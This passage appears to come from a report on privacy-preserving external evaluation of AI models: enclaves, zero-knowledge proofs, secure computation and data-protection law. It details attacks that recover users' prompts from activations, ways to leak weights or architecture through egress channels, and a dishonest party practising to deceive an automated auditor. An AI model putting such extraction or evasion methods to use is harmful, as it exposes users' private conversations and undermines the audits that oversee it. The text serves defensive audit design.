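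The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from a model's activations one token at a time. The activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so the attacker runs the model on one candidate token after another until the activations match. Knowing the first token, the attacker then finds the second in the same way, and so on. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T × V attempts, where V is the size of the vocabulary. The attacker can shorten the search by using gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, SIPIT tried only about 270 candidates per token. It recovered every ten-token prompt in the test, taking about nine minutes for each.

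The attacker needs activations from every position and a way to run the model on new text. An institute would not have the weights, but it could get both through a glass-box interface. Withholding gradients would slow the attack. For 20-token prompts on GPT-2 Small, the search took 28 seconds with gradients and over an hour without them.

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng et al., 2025) considers a dishonest safety auditor who sees a model's activations but not its weights. The auditor sends the model many prompts, keeps the activations, and trains a second model to translate them back into text. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the recovered text scored 81.6 out of 100 on a measure of matching tokens. An attacker who also had the weights scored 86.9 on a medical query of 4,112 tokens. In the paper's tests on long prompts with the weights, the attacker never recovered the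 text word for word, but an inexact copy can still reveal a patient's condition.

Releasing only the activations from late layers doesn't reliably protect prompts. In a comparison by Dong and colleagues, exact reconstructions of short prompts fell from 53% at the second layer of Llama 2 to 4% at the last. However, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reports recovering up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2. Releasing the activations for only one token isn't dependable protection either. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that, after training on 2.68 million examples, reconstructs the approximate meaning of a prompt from a single list of 2,048 numbers.

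These experiments used small or medium-sized open models, and recovery from a much larger closed one could be harder. Dong and colleagues tried to block the attack that works without weights by rounding the activations, deleting some of them, and adding noise in two different ways. None of these defenses stopped the attack without also badly damaging the model's performance.

It is harmless for the institute to recover its own questions from activations, but if it studies activations from users' conversations, it in effect receives those conversations. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores such activations should have the same data-protection duties as someone who stores the text. The developer's staff could also learn the institute's questions by inspecting raw activations before release. A double-blind study therefore needs a program inside the enclave to do the egress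 check, under rules that both sides have approved.

### How much may leave the enclave

A limit on the amount of data is the easiest egress rule to enforce. The following example is illustrative and does not describe a particular model. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and the model has 100 layers and a hidden width of 10,000, with each activation taking up 2 bytes. Recording one activation list per layer for every token gives

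1,000 × 100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000 bytes = 2 GB

A probe that returns one 4-byte score per token gives

1,000 × 4 bytes = 4,000 bytes = 4 kB

Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 GB. The last column below assumes that the enclave's only connection to the outside carries one megabit per second.

| What leaves | Size | Share of the weights' size | Time on the slow connection |
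|---|---|---|---|
| Probe scores for one prompt | 4 kB | 0.0000004% | 0.03 seconds |
| Raw activations for one prompt | 2 GB | 0.2% | About 4.4 hours |
| The weights | 1 TB | 100% | About 93 days |

If the institute received only probe scores, it could study 250,000 such prompts before receiving 1 GB of data. With raw activations, 500 prompts would produce as much data as the weights, and a thief could hide a copy of the weights in that traffic. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that a cable's limited capacity restricts theft even when the security software fails. A slow cable would therefore be a sensible backup for the egress check, as long as the evaluator needs only scores. A thief could compress the weights to get them out in less than 93 days, so the connection should also have a limit on the total data sent.

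A byte limit does not protect small secrets such as the model's hidden width, which fits into 2 bytes. Even 14 yes-or-no answers can reveal any width up to 16,384, because each answer can halve the range of possible values.

It also doesn't stop someone from training a copy of the model on its replies, because text takes up very little space. A million replies of 500 tokens, at roughly 4 bytes per token, come to 2 GB, which is the same size as the raw activations for one prompt and 0.2% of the size of the weights. That could be enough to teach another model much of what the first one does well. Any customer can collect such replies from a commercial model, so the enclave adds no danger there. But customers can't query a version without safeguards, so for that version the developer would want to limit the number and length of the replies, or keep them in the enclave and release only the scores.

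Probe scores need their own limit. Each score from a simple probe gives one equation about a token's activations. If the institute can run h different probes on the same token, it can solve the resulting h equations for all h activations. In the example, that would take 10,000 probes and 40 kB. The egress check therefore has to count how many probes the institute has applied to each token over the whole project, because each request looks harmless by itself.

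### Approved calculations and free exploration

Developers will find it easiest to accept a fixed calculation that both sides approve beforehand. For example, the institute might get one average score for test-like prompts and another for ordinary ones. Nobody can learn much about the model from two averages, and the developer's staff need to review the code only once.

If the averages differ, the institute will want to know why. The probe may be responding to chemistry vocabulary instead of signs of a test, as one of the patterns in the replication of the hidden-objective study did. To find out, the institute has to try chemistry prompts that look nothing like a test, then perhaps probe another layer, then examine the words where the score jumps. It could not have written these steps into the original agreement. If each step took a day to approve, a working week of access would allow only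 five. Each request would also show the developer what the institute suspected.

Approving commands instead of questions would avoid most of this delay, and a standard interface makes that possible. The two sides could agree once that the institute may read certain layers, apply probes and steer the model, with a limit on the total amount of information it may take out. If the enclave returns only yes or no, k questions have at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, so they transfer at most k bits, however the researcher chooses them. A thousand answers therefore transfer at most 125 bytes. That allows plenty of exploration and is far too little to steal the weights, but it is more than enough to reveal the hidden width, so the agreement would also have to forbid commands that could reveal the architecture.

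Coarse answers also make exploration harder. Much of the work on internals consists of looking at unexpected examples, and an investigator who can ask only yes-or-no questions has to think of an explanation before testing it. The institute can do some of this exploration on an open model first. That helps it choose methods but not the probe's factors, because width and internal patterns differ between models.

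*Auditor in a box*, a post about outside audits, proposes using an open-weight language model as the investigator. The model would run in an enclave under a plan that both sides have signed and neither can change alone. It would read both sides' material and give each side only the outputs that the plan assigns to that side. The post suggests using it for safety monitoring with a fixed scope and for regular checks on a developer's practices. A more capable version could explore another model's activations freely and release a short report.

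That would go well beyond the post, which relies on the language model only to classify familiar kinds of material. Both sides can test an identical copy of the model offline, which lets them check its judgement but also lets a dishonest party practise deceiving it. The AI agent in AuditBench made poor use of the tools for reading internals, so an automated investigator might also miss things a person would notice. For now, a developer that wants outsiders to search for unknown problems has to accept that they will learn something about the model.

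### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the hardest kind of access to protect because the institute has to change the model as well as observe it. The institute needs this access to check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

Both sides have secrets to protect during the training. The institute's examples may describe hazardous biology, so the institute won't want to show them to the developer. But if the examples are encrypted, the developer can't tell whether the institute is testing the model or turning it into an assistant for making weapons. If the training succeeds, the enclave will contain a model that gives dangerous help on request.

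The training also produces gradients that need protecting. Each weight has one, so a full set contains as many numbers as the model. Dong and colleagues cite earlier attacks that recovered training text from the gradients of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also infer how a developer's ordinary fine-tuning service works by comparing the model's last layer before and after fine-tuning.

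In a workable arrangement, the developer would approve the training method without seeing the examples. The enclave would train the model, test it at fixed intervals, release only the test scores, and destroy the altered weights when it shuts down. The institute could still use the scores to answer its question. If the model gets 10% of the biology questions right at first and 70% after a hundred examples, it probably already had the knowledge. If it needs tens of thousands of examples to reach 70%, the institute may have taught it the subject.

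This would work much less well for the highest level of access that Charnock and colleagues describe, in which evaluators fine-tune the model towards a goal they choose. To find out what else has changed in the model, they have to question it freely, and the model's replies are the dangerous material that the developer wanted to contain.

The main obstacle to fine-tuning in an enclave may be memory, because full fine-tuning usually stores several additional numbers for every weight. Speed is a smaller problem, since Asad and Grunseid measured only modest slowdowns for training in an enclave. The institute could instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones. This needs far less memory and leaves the developer's model unchanged. The adapter would have to stay in the enclave too, because its dimensions normally match the model's and would reveal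 the hidden width. McCann-Sayles and Verma do not include fine-tuning among the functions they list for Pour Demain's design.

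## Zero-knowledge proofs and computation on encrypted data

An enclave protects secrets only as well as its chip does. Zero-knowledge proofs, secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption avoid this dependence on hardware. All three require far more computation than an enclave, although the amount needed for proofs fell sharply in 2026.

### Committing to a model and proving its score

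A commitment is a short number, such as a hash, that the developer calculates from the model's weights and publishes. It hides the weights but stops the developer from swapping in others later.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to attach proofs to a model's test results. For a test with 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, the steps would be as follows.

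1. The developer publishes h = H(W), where W is the weights and H is a hash function.
2. The institute gives the developer the questions, the answer key and the scoring rule.
3. The developer's software rewrites the model as a circuit, a fixed list of simple arithmetic steps.
4. The developer runs the model on every question and records the numbers that the proof needs.
5. For each answer, it generates a proof that a model whose weights have the hash h gave that answer.
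6. A further proof establishes that all 1,000 proofs are valid and counts the correct answers.
7. Anyone can check the final proof against h without seeing the weights.

Suppose the model gets 870 questions right. If xᵢ is a question, yᵢ its correct answer and f the model, the developer has proved that it knows weights W for which

H(W) = h and [f(x₁, W) = y₁] + … + [f(x₁₀₀₀, W) = y₁₀₀₀] = 870

Each square bracket counts as 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Readers learn that the score is 87%, but not which questions the model got wrong. The developer could skip step 6 and publish the separate proofs, which takes less computation but reveals every answer.

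Checking takes much less work than repeating the test because the software encodes the recorded numbers as polynomials, which it can check at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the degree is about a million (2²⁰) and the point is chosen at random from 2¹²⁴ possibilities, a false record passes with probability at most 2²⁰ ÷ 2¹²⁴ = 2⁻¹⁰⁴.

The proof leaves three important things open.

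- **Whether the test was meaningful.** South and colleagues write that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A wrong answer key gives a wrong score with a valid proof. The 1,000 questions are also only a sample of the subject, so even with a good key the model's true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 85% to 89%. In a test for dangerous knowledge, the developer might prefer a low score and could get one honestly by using a poor prompt.
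- **Whether the developer had seen the questions.** If the developer publishes h before it receives them, it can't have trained that model on them afterwards. But it has them from step 2 onwards, so the institute can't safely use them on the next model.
- **Whether users get the same model.** The proof covers 1,000 answers and nothing that the developer serves to its customers.

South and colleagues address the last gap by letting an auditor challenge individual replies. The developer answers customers at normal speed, and the auditor later picks some replies and asks for proofs that the committed model could have produced them. If one reply in ten came from another model, 30 random challenges would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of catching at least one. The developer must not know in advance which replies the auditor will pick.

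### The first demonstrations

The largest language model that South and colleagues tested was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters. Generating one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte key file. Checking the proof took under three seconds. Each proof covers one token, so proving 1,000 one-letter answers would have taken a single machine 32 days. An image decoder with four times as many parameters took only 142 seconds per proof, because proving time depends on the number of operations a model performs and not directly on its size.

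*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits cryptographically to the training data as well as the weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for any function of the data and weights to be computed, and the developer publishes the result with a proof that it is correct. The researchers tested it on small image classifiers and a film recommender.

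| Audit | What the proof establishes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | How highly the recommender ranks an item, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| Censorship, more precise | The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Copyright | That none of 1,020 training images resembles a given work | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How the recommender would change after different training | $8,456 |

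The institute could adapt the copyright audit to check whether its questions had leaked into a model's training data. The developer would first have to prove that the model was trained on the data it committed to, since otherwise it could commit to a copy with the questions removed. Proving this is the hard part for a large language model. In ZkAudit, proving a single training step on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes training as substantially harder to prove than inference because it runs for so long, it often involves randomness, and each step depends on the previous ones. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and can't detect harmful examples planted in the data.

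### Why transformers are hard to prove

Most of the work in a transformer, the design behind today's language models, consists of multiplying and adding, which suits a circuit. The exceptions are non-linear steps such as softmax, which turns a list of scores x₁, x₂, … into proportions that add up to 1:

yᵢ = e^(xᵢ) ÷ (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …)

A circuit works with whole numbers and cannot directly calculate exponentials or divide. Programmers therefore multiply every value by a scale factor, look up exponentials in a table, and prove each division by multiplying back. For example, to prove that 17 ÷ 5 is 3 with remainder 2, the circuit checks that 17 = 5 × 3 + 2 and that 2 is less than 5.

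Waiwitlikhit and colleagues show how easily rounding can distort softmax results. If two scores have exponentials of 0.5 and 1, the sum is 1.5 and softmax should return 0.333 and 0.667. With a scale factor of 1,000, the exponentials become 500 and 1,000 and the sum becomes 1,500. Dividing and rounding to whole numbers then gives 0 and 1. Scaling the sum back down first rounds 1.5 up to 2, and the results, 250 and 500, are a quarter too low. Scaling the exponentials up a second time before dividing solves the problem, since 500,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 333 and 1,000,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 667. More precision requires larger tables, which make the proof slower.

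Softmax also occurs very often, because each attention head in a transformer compares every token with other tokens in the text and applies softmax to the resulting scores. With 12 heads and 512 tokens, the full grid has 12 × 512 × 512, or about 3.1 million, scores per layer, and doubling the length of the text quadruples that number. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) found that softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time for four models with one to two billion parameters at 512 tokens.

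### The largest models so far

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It proves replies from Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion parameters, 1.6 million times as many as the nanoGPT model. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system from the same month, which proves models with about 32 billion parameters.

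Raw times are hard to compare because the models and texts differ in size. The last column of the table shows each time divided by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters (in billions) the model uses per token.

| System | Model | Text | Reported time or speed | Milliseconds per token per billion parameters used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | Under 15 minutes | Under 34 |
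| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | About 3,200 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | About 0.7 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | Windows of 1,024 tokens | 110 tokens per second | About 0.6 |

The zkLLM figure comes from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), and the VerInf figure from Anthropic's technical report, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so small differences in the last column mean little, but the gap between zkLLM and the two newest systems is large enough to be meaningful. In Solberg's own comparison, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

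Figures from very short texts don't belong in this table. When *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) lengthened the text for two GPT-2 models from 4 to 32 tokens, proving time grew only by a factor of about 1.8, so the time per token fell by more than three quarters. *Toward Web 4.0* also gives 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B, but according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the preprint that figure comes from describes no experimental setup.

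With FlashProve, the institute's test would take hours instead of weeks. If each of the 1,000 questions filled a window of 1,024 tokens, one H100 chip would need

1,000 × 1,024 ÷ 110 ≈ 9,300 seconds, or about 2.6 hours

By default, FlashProve proves one token per window, the one the model scores highest, which is enough for a one-letter answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The thousand proofs would therefore fill about 19 gigabytes and take under five hours to check one after another.

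Proving every reply to every customer would still take too much computation. Help Net Security reports an overhead of about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary processing, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Proving one random reply in 1,000 would add only about 7% to 9% to a developer's GPU time.

Sable's proofs cost only 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, but they aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model entirely. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture. Infobae adds that the time taken to generate a proof might also leak information about the weights, a risk Anthropic left for later.

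### The model that runs and the model in the proof

FlashProve and Sable prove the output of an integer copy of the model. Commercial models use floating-point numbers, which computers round differently depending on the chip and on how the software groups the calculations. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two tokens have almost equal scores, and every later token may then change too.

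According to Solberg, FlashProve's copy picked a different top token from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At 93.2% agreement, and assuming each position is independent, about 3% of 50-token replies would match throughout (0.932⁵⁰). Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the copy's first choice at every position. An honest developer could therefore fail a strict challenge. FlashProve offers a looser check for stored replies, but passing it gives weaker evidence.

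The difference between the integer copy and the original model matters less for a test score. Sable's copies of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on the MMLU benchmark, although Solberg's copy of Qwen2.5-32B predicted a different next token from the original at nearly 14% of positions. The original model's score would probably be close to the copy's 870 correct answers. Results could differ much more on a test of how the model behaves over long tasks. The developer could avoid the problem by serving the integer copy to its customers, with some loss of quality.

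Song (2026), an independent researcher, proposes a different solution in *FlashProve-Next*. The developer serves its ordinary model and later proves randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, allowing for normal rounding. If half the calculation is wrong, k checks all miss it with a probability of (1/2)ᵏ. A dishonest developer could privately try again and again until it got a lucky selection, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and takes 105 samples from each of three groups:

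2⁶⁴ × (1/2)¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

The drawback is that, with the default settings, a developer could get just under half of the calculation wrong every time and still pass. Song's published tests are also much smaller than Anthropic's. In a lighter setting with 153 samples, a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a GPU. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reached 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of a model's layers, but that result comes from a single run.

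### Secure multi-party computation

In all these proofs, the developer sees the questions. Secure multi-party computation can hide both the questions from the developer and the weights from the institute. The usual method is secret sharing, in which each side splits its numbers into random-looking parts and gives one part to the other side.

Suppose the developer's secret weight is 7, the institute's secret input is 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The developer picks 62 at random as one share and calculates 45 as the other, since 62 + 45 = 107, which ends in 07. The institute splits 5 into 81 and 24 in the same way. Each side now holds one share of each number.

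| | Share of 7 | Share of 5 | Sum of its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 62 | 81 | 43 |
| Institute | 45 | 24 | 69 |

Adding the last column gives 43 + 69 = 112, which ends in 12, the correct sum. Neither side could have worked out the other's number from its share, because every value from 0 to 99 was equally likely.

Multiplication is harder because the two sides have to exchange messages. They first prepare shares of two random numbers and of their product, for example a = 3, b = 4 and ab = 12, without either side learning these values. They then reveal only the differences 7 − 3 = 4 and 5 − 4 = 1, which say nothing about 7 and 5 as long as a and b stay secret. The product follows from

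7 × 5 = ab + 4 × b + 1 × a + 4 × 1 = 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35

Each side can calculate its share of this result from its shares of a, b and ab.

Non-linear steps need many such exchanges. To find the largest score before a softmax, the two sides have to compare numbers that neither knows. A share of 62 does not reveal that the number is 7, so they typically have to break the numbers into shared binary digits and compare those. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each layer needs 30 exchanges in sequence, and a message takes 10 milliseconds to travel there and back. The delay alone is 80 × 30 × 0.01 = 24 seconds per token, or more than three hours for a 500-token reply.

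A dishonest participant can also change the result. If the developer reported 44 instead of 43 in the example, the sum would come out as 13 and the institute would not notice. Protocols that catch this send much more data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer image classifier this way could take up to 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in network fees. An evaluation would need far less communication than training, but a modern language model is vastly larger than that classifier.

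### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption needs fewer messages. The institute encrypts its questions and sends them to the developer, which keeps the weights on its own computers and runs the model there on the encrypted text. The developer then returns an encrypted reply that only the institute can read.

In a toy version of computation on encrypted data, the institute chooses a secret key, 1,009, and encrypts each number by adding a random multiple of the key. The number 7 might become 7 + 3 × 1,009 = 3,034, and 5 might become 5 + 8 × 1,009 = 8,077. The developer adds or multiplies the encrypted numbers, and the institute divides the result by 1,009 and takes the remainder, which is 12 for the sum or 35 for the product.

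| Operation | Encrypted result | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 3,034 + 8,077 | 11,111 | 12 |
| 3,034 × 8,077 | 24,505,618 | 35 |

This version is easy to break, since two encryptions of the same number differ by a multiple of the key. Real schemes prevent this by adding a small random error to each encrypted number. The errors grow with every operation, especially multiplication, and would eventually make the answer impossible to recover, so the computer has to refresh the encrypted numbers periodically, which is slow.

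Most schemes suited to neural networks offer only addition and multiplication, so softmax is again hard to compute. Programmers replace its exponential with a polynomial, for instance e^x ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6. At x = −1 this gives 0.33, fairly close to the true value of 0.37. At x = −5 it gives −12.3 instead of 0.007, and a proportion can't be negative. A polynomial that works over a wider range needs more multiplications, and so more refreshing.

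Encryption alone doesn't show that the developer used the right model. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that once a model can run on hidden inputs, checking that the provider ran it honestly adds little overhead. Writing in February 2026, before FlashProve, they saw this as an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs, which they considered infeasible for large models.

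### Benchmarks with hashed answers

A much simpler use of cryptography protects only a benchmark's answer key. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions openly but each correct answer only as a hash. Anyone can test a model by hashing its answer and comparing the result with the published hash, and the benchmark doesn't reveal dangerous answers to readers who don't already know them.

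The weakness is that someone can guess answers and check them against the hash. A multiple-choice question with four options takes at most four guesses. If the answer is one of 10,000 known chemicals, a computer can hash the whole list almost instantly. The publisher can choose a deliberately slow hash function, but even at one second per guess, hashing the list takes less than three hours. An answer that combines two chemicals from the list has 100 million possibilities, which would take one processor over three years at that speed but a thousand processors only about 28 hours. A capable language model could shorten the search by suggesting the most likely answers first.

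Longer answers are safer but harder to score, because the hash matches only if the model writes exactly the expected text. A model that answers "H₂O₂" instead of "hydrogen peroxide" gets no credit. Hashing also leaves the questions unprotected. The method therefore suits tests whose questions are safe to publish and whose answers are short, unambiguous, and drawn from a very large range of possibilities.

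### How these methods compare with enclaves

| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Multi-party computation | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What one must trust | The chip makers and whoever controls the machine | The mathematics and the checking software | That the parties don't pool their shares, and in cheaper versions that they follow the protocol | The mathematics, and the developer's choice of model |
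| Main cost | Usually well under half of the normal speed | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time with FlashProve | Constant messages between the parties | Heavy calculation on encrypted numbers |
| Does it hide the questions from the developer? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it hide the weights from the evaluator? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, because they stay with the developer |
| Does it suit open-ended study? | Yes, within limits on what leaves | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |

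Zero-knowledge proofs still require some trust in people. FlashProve's designers used Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, to prove that their protocol is sound. Help Net Security notes that the paper, the Lean version and the fast program might not match exactly, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

In principle, a proof could cover a study of internals, for example by showing that a probe gave a certain average score on the committed model's activations. But the developer would learn which probe the institute used, and each follow-up question would need another circuit and another proof. An enclave would be far more useful to an investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence others must be able to recheck later,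 and enclaves where the parties accept the hardware.

Assessments of what is practical have become outdated quickly. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference as still requiring research and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them. FlashProve appeared two months later. It remains an unmaintained research prototype limited to 1,024 tokens, and Anthropic has not announced plans to use it for Claude, according to Ticong.

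A developer can still prove some narrow claims, such as a model's score on a fixed set of short questions, if the questions no longer need to be secret and an integer copy of the model is acceptable. For a few dollars, it can also prove an agreed fact about a small model, such as how a recommender ranks an item. The most useful claim for safety work is that a particular reply came from a particular version of a model. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants gave this application considerable attention and describes it as feasible with current methods.

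Such proofs could complement an enclave. The institute would run its secret biology questions in the enclave, which would also calculate the commitment to the weights. The developer would later prove that a random sample of its replies to customers came from the committed weights, and the institute would not have to trust the developer's hardware for this check. This would work only if the enclave tested the same integer copy of the model that the proofs cover.

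## Laws that restrict what can be shared

A developer and an institute that agree to use an enclave or a proof still have to comply with the law. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws assuming that anyone who uses information can see it, so it is often unclear how those laws apply when only a program reads the information.

In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (March 2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, listed three risks of giving outsiders access to AI systems: researchers could face legal claims, developers could lose trade secrets and their controls against misuse, and an evaluation could reveal people's private data. NTIA suggested APIs to reduce the risks to developers and PETs to reduce the risk to privacy. For the risk of legal claims, it pointed only to a legal remedy, a protection from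 liability that several commenters had proposed.

### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Usage records are full of personal data, and training data often contains it. Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis and must follow rules on what they may use it for and where they may send it.

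| Rule | What a study of users' conversations needs | What changes if the institute receives only totals |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A recognised ground, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the users' own interests don't outweigh | The intrusion is smaller, so a legitimate interest is easier to defend |
| Sensitive data | A further ground for data on health, religion, politics and similar subjects | Little, because a program still analyses those conversations |
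| Purpose limitation | A purpose compatible with the original one; scientific research counts if it has suitable safeguards | The PET can be one of the safeguards |
| Transfers outside the EU | A destination the EU has approved, or a contract and any extra protection it needs | No personal data leave, provided the totals identify nobody |

Under the GDPR, running a program on conversations inside an enclave counts as processing. The definition includes storing, consulting and using data by automated means, and makes no exception for encrypted memory. The developer therefore needs a legal basis even if no human reads the conversations.

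The institute may have duties too. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the EU Court of Justice held that a German education company shared responsibility with Facebook for data about visitors to its fan page. The company received only anonymous statistics, but it had helped choose what Facebook measured. An institute that writes a query for a developer's records is in a similar position and could share responsibility for conversations it has never seen and can't look up. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand who informs users and who answers their requests.

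The transfer rules are less clear for an enclave outside the EU. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, accepted that strong encryption can protect data stored abroad, and that splitting data between parties in different countries can protect them during a computation. It found no adequate technical protection for cases where a foreign cloud company needs the data unencrypted and local authorities have excessive powers to demand them. An enclave falls between these cases, because the chip decrypts the data but the cloud company can't normally read them. Regulators have some reason for caution, since a government that can give orders to the company can also get physical access to its servers, which the TEE.fail attack required.

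### Coded data after EDPS v SRB

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Pseudonymous data, in which a code replaces each person's name, have been harder to classify because somebody usually keeps the list linking codes to names. Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal* describes an earlier assumption in the EU that such data were personal for everyone as long as anyone held the list.

The EU Court of Justice rejected that assumption in September 2025 in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The case concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks. After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the SRB asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees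 EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors about this.

Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the decision's three main holdings. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Coded data are not always personal data for the organisation that receives them. The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) adds that this duty depends on the collecting organisation's viewpoint, not the recipient's.

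Suppose a developer gives the institute 10,000 conversations with codes instead of account names. The conversations remain personal data for the developer, but they may not be personal data for the institute if it has no realistic way to identify the users. If a user mentions her name, employer and illness, however, removing her account name does little to hide her identity. Some conversations could therefore be personal data for the institute while others are not, and the institute can't tell which without reading them.

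The ruling helps the recipient more than the developer. A developer that shares coded conversations must already have told users who would receive them, or at least what kind of organisation would, so it should add independent safety researchers to its privacy notice before it collects the data. If it releases only anonymous totals, the institute receives no personal data and the developer largely avoids this problem, though it must still tell users what it does with their conversations.

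EU governments want to write this approach into the GDPR. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed on 21 October 2026 to keep the definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on coded data. The same data could then be personal for a developer and the contractors that process it on the developer's behalf, but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. An evaluator that works on the developer's instructions might therefore face stricter rules than one that sets its own questions.

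The privacy group noyb reads the Council's text as narrowing the law. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports its objection that user IDs and similar codes would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data counted as personal. A new article can change how organisations apply a definition without changing its wording, so both descriptions can be right. Noyb also objects to a proposed Article 88bis, which it says would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI. That might give a developer a ready legal basis for safety studies, but also for many uses unrelated to safety.

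The Council also supports a principles-based definition of "scientific research" with some targeted exemptions, according to Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Depending on the final wording, this could help evaluators that are not universities. None of it was law in November 2026. Negotiations begin only after the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

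### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

Courts can order a developer to release conversations that it wants to keep private. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they asked for a sample of ChatGPT conversations to find out how often it repeated their articles. Both sides accepted that a sample was necessary, because OpenAI stores tens of billions of conversations in compressed form and can't search their text without decompressing them. The news organisations first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, and the two sides eventually agreed on 20 million.

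They then disagreed about who should search it. OpenAI offered to look for the plaintiffs' articles with agreed search terms and hand over the matches. The plaintiffs wanted all 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the plaintiffs.

In its formal objection, OpenAI (2025) relied on the plaintiffs' earlier estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The plaintiffs had since proposed 14% to 24%, the share of conversations that researchers had classified as seeking information. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter that some of these conversations, such as one asking how to poach an egg, have nothing to do with a newspaper's copyright.

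OpenAI also raised the risk of re-identification. In 2006, it noted, two Times reporters identified a woman from search queries that the internet company AOL had released without names. OpenAI cited two cases in which courts had protected irrelevant conversations. One involved wiretapped telephone calls, and in the other, a judge ordered the use of search terms on the chat logs of the weight-loss company Noom and refused to release the remaining conversations of about 2,500 users.

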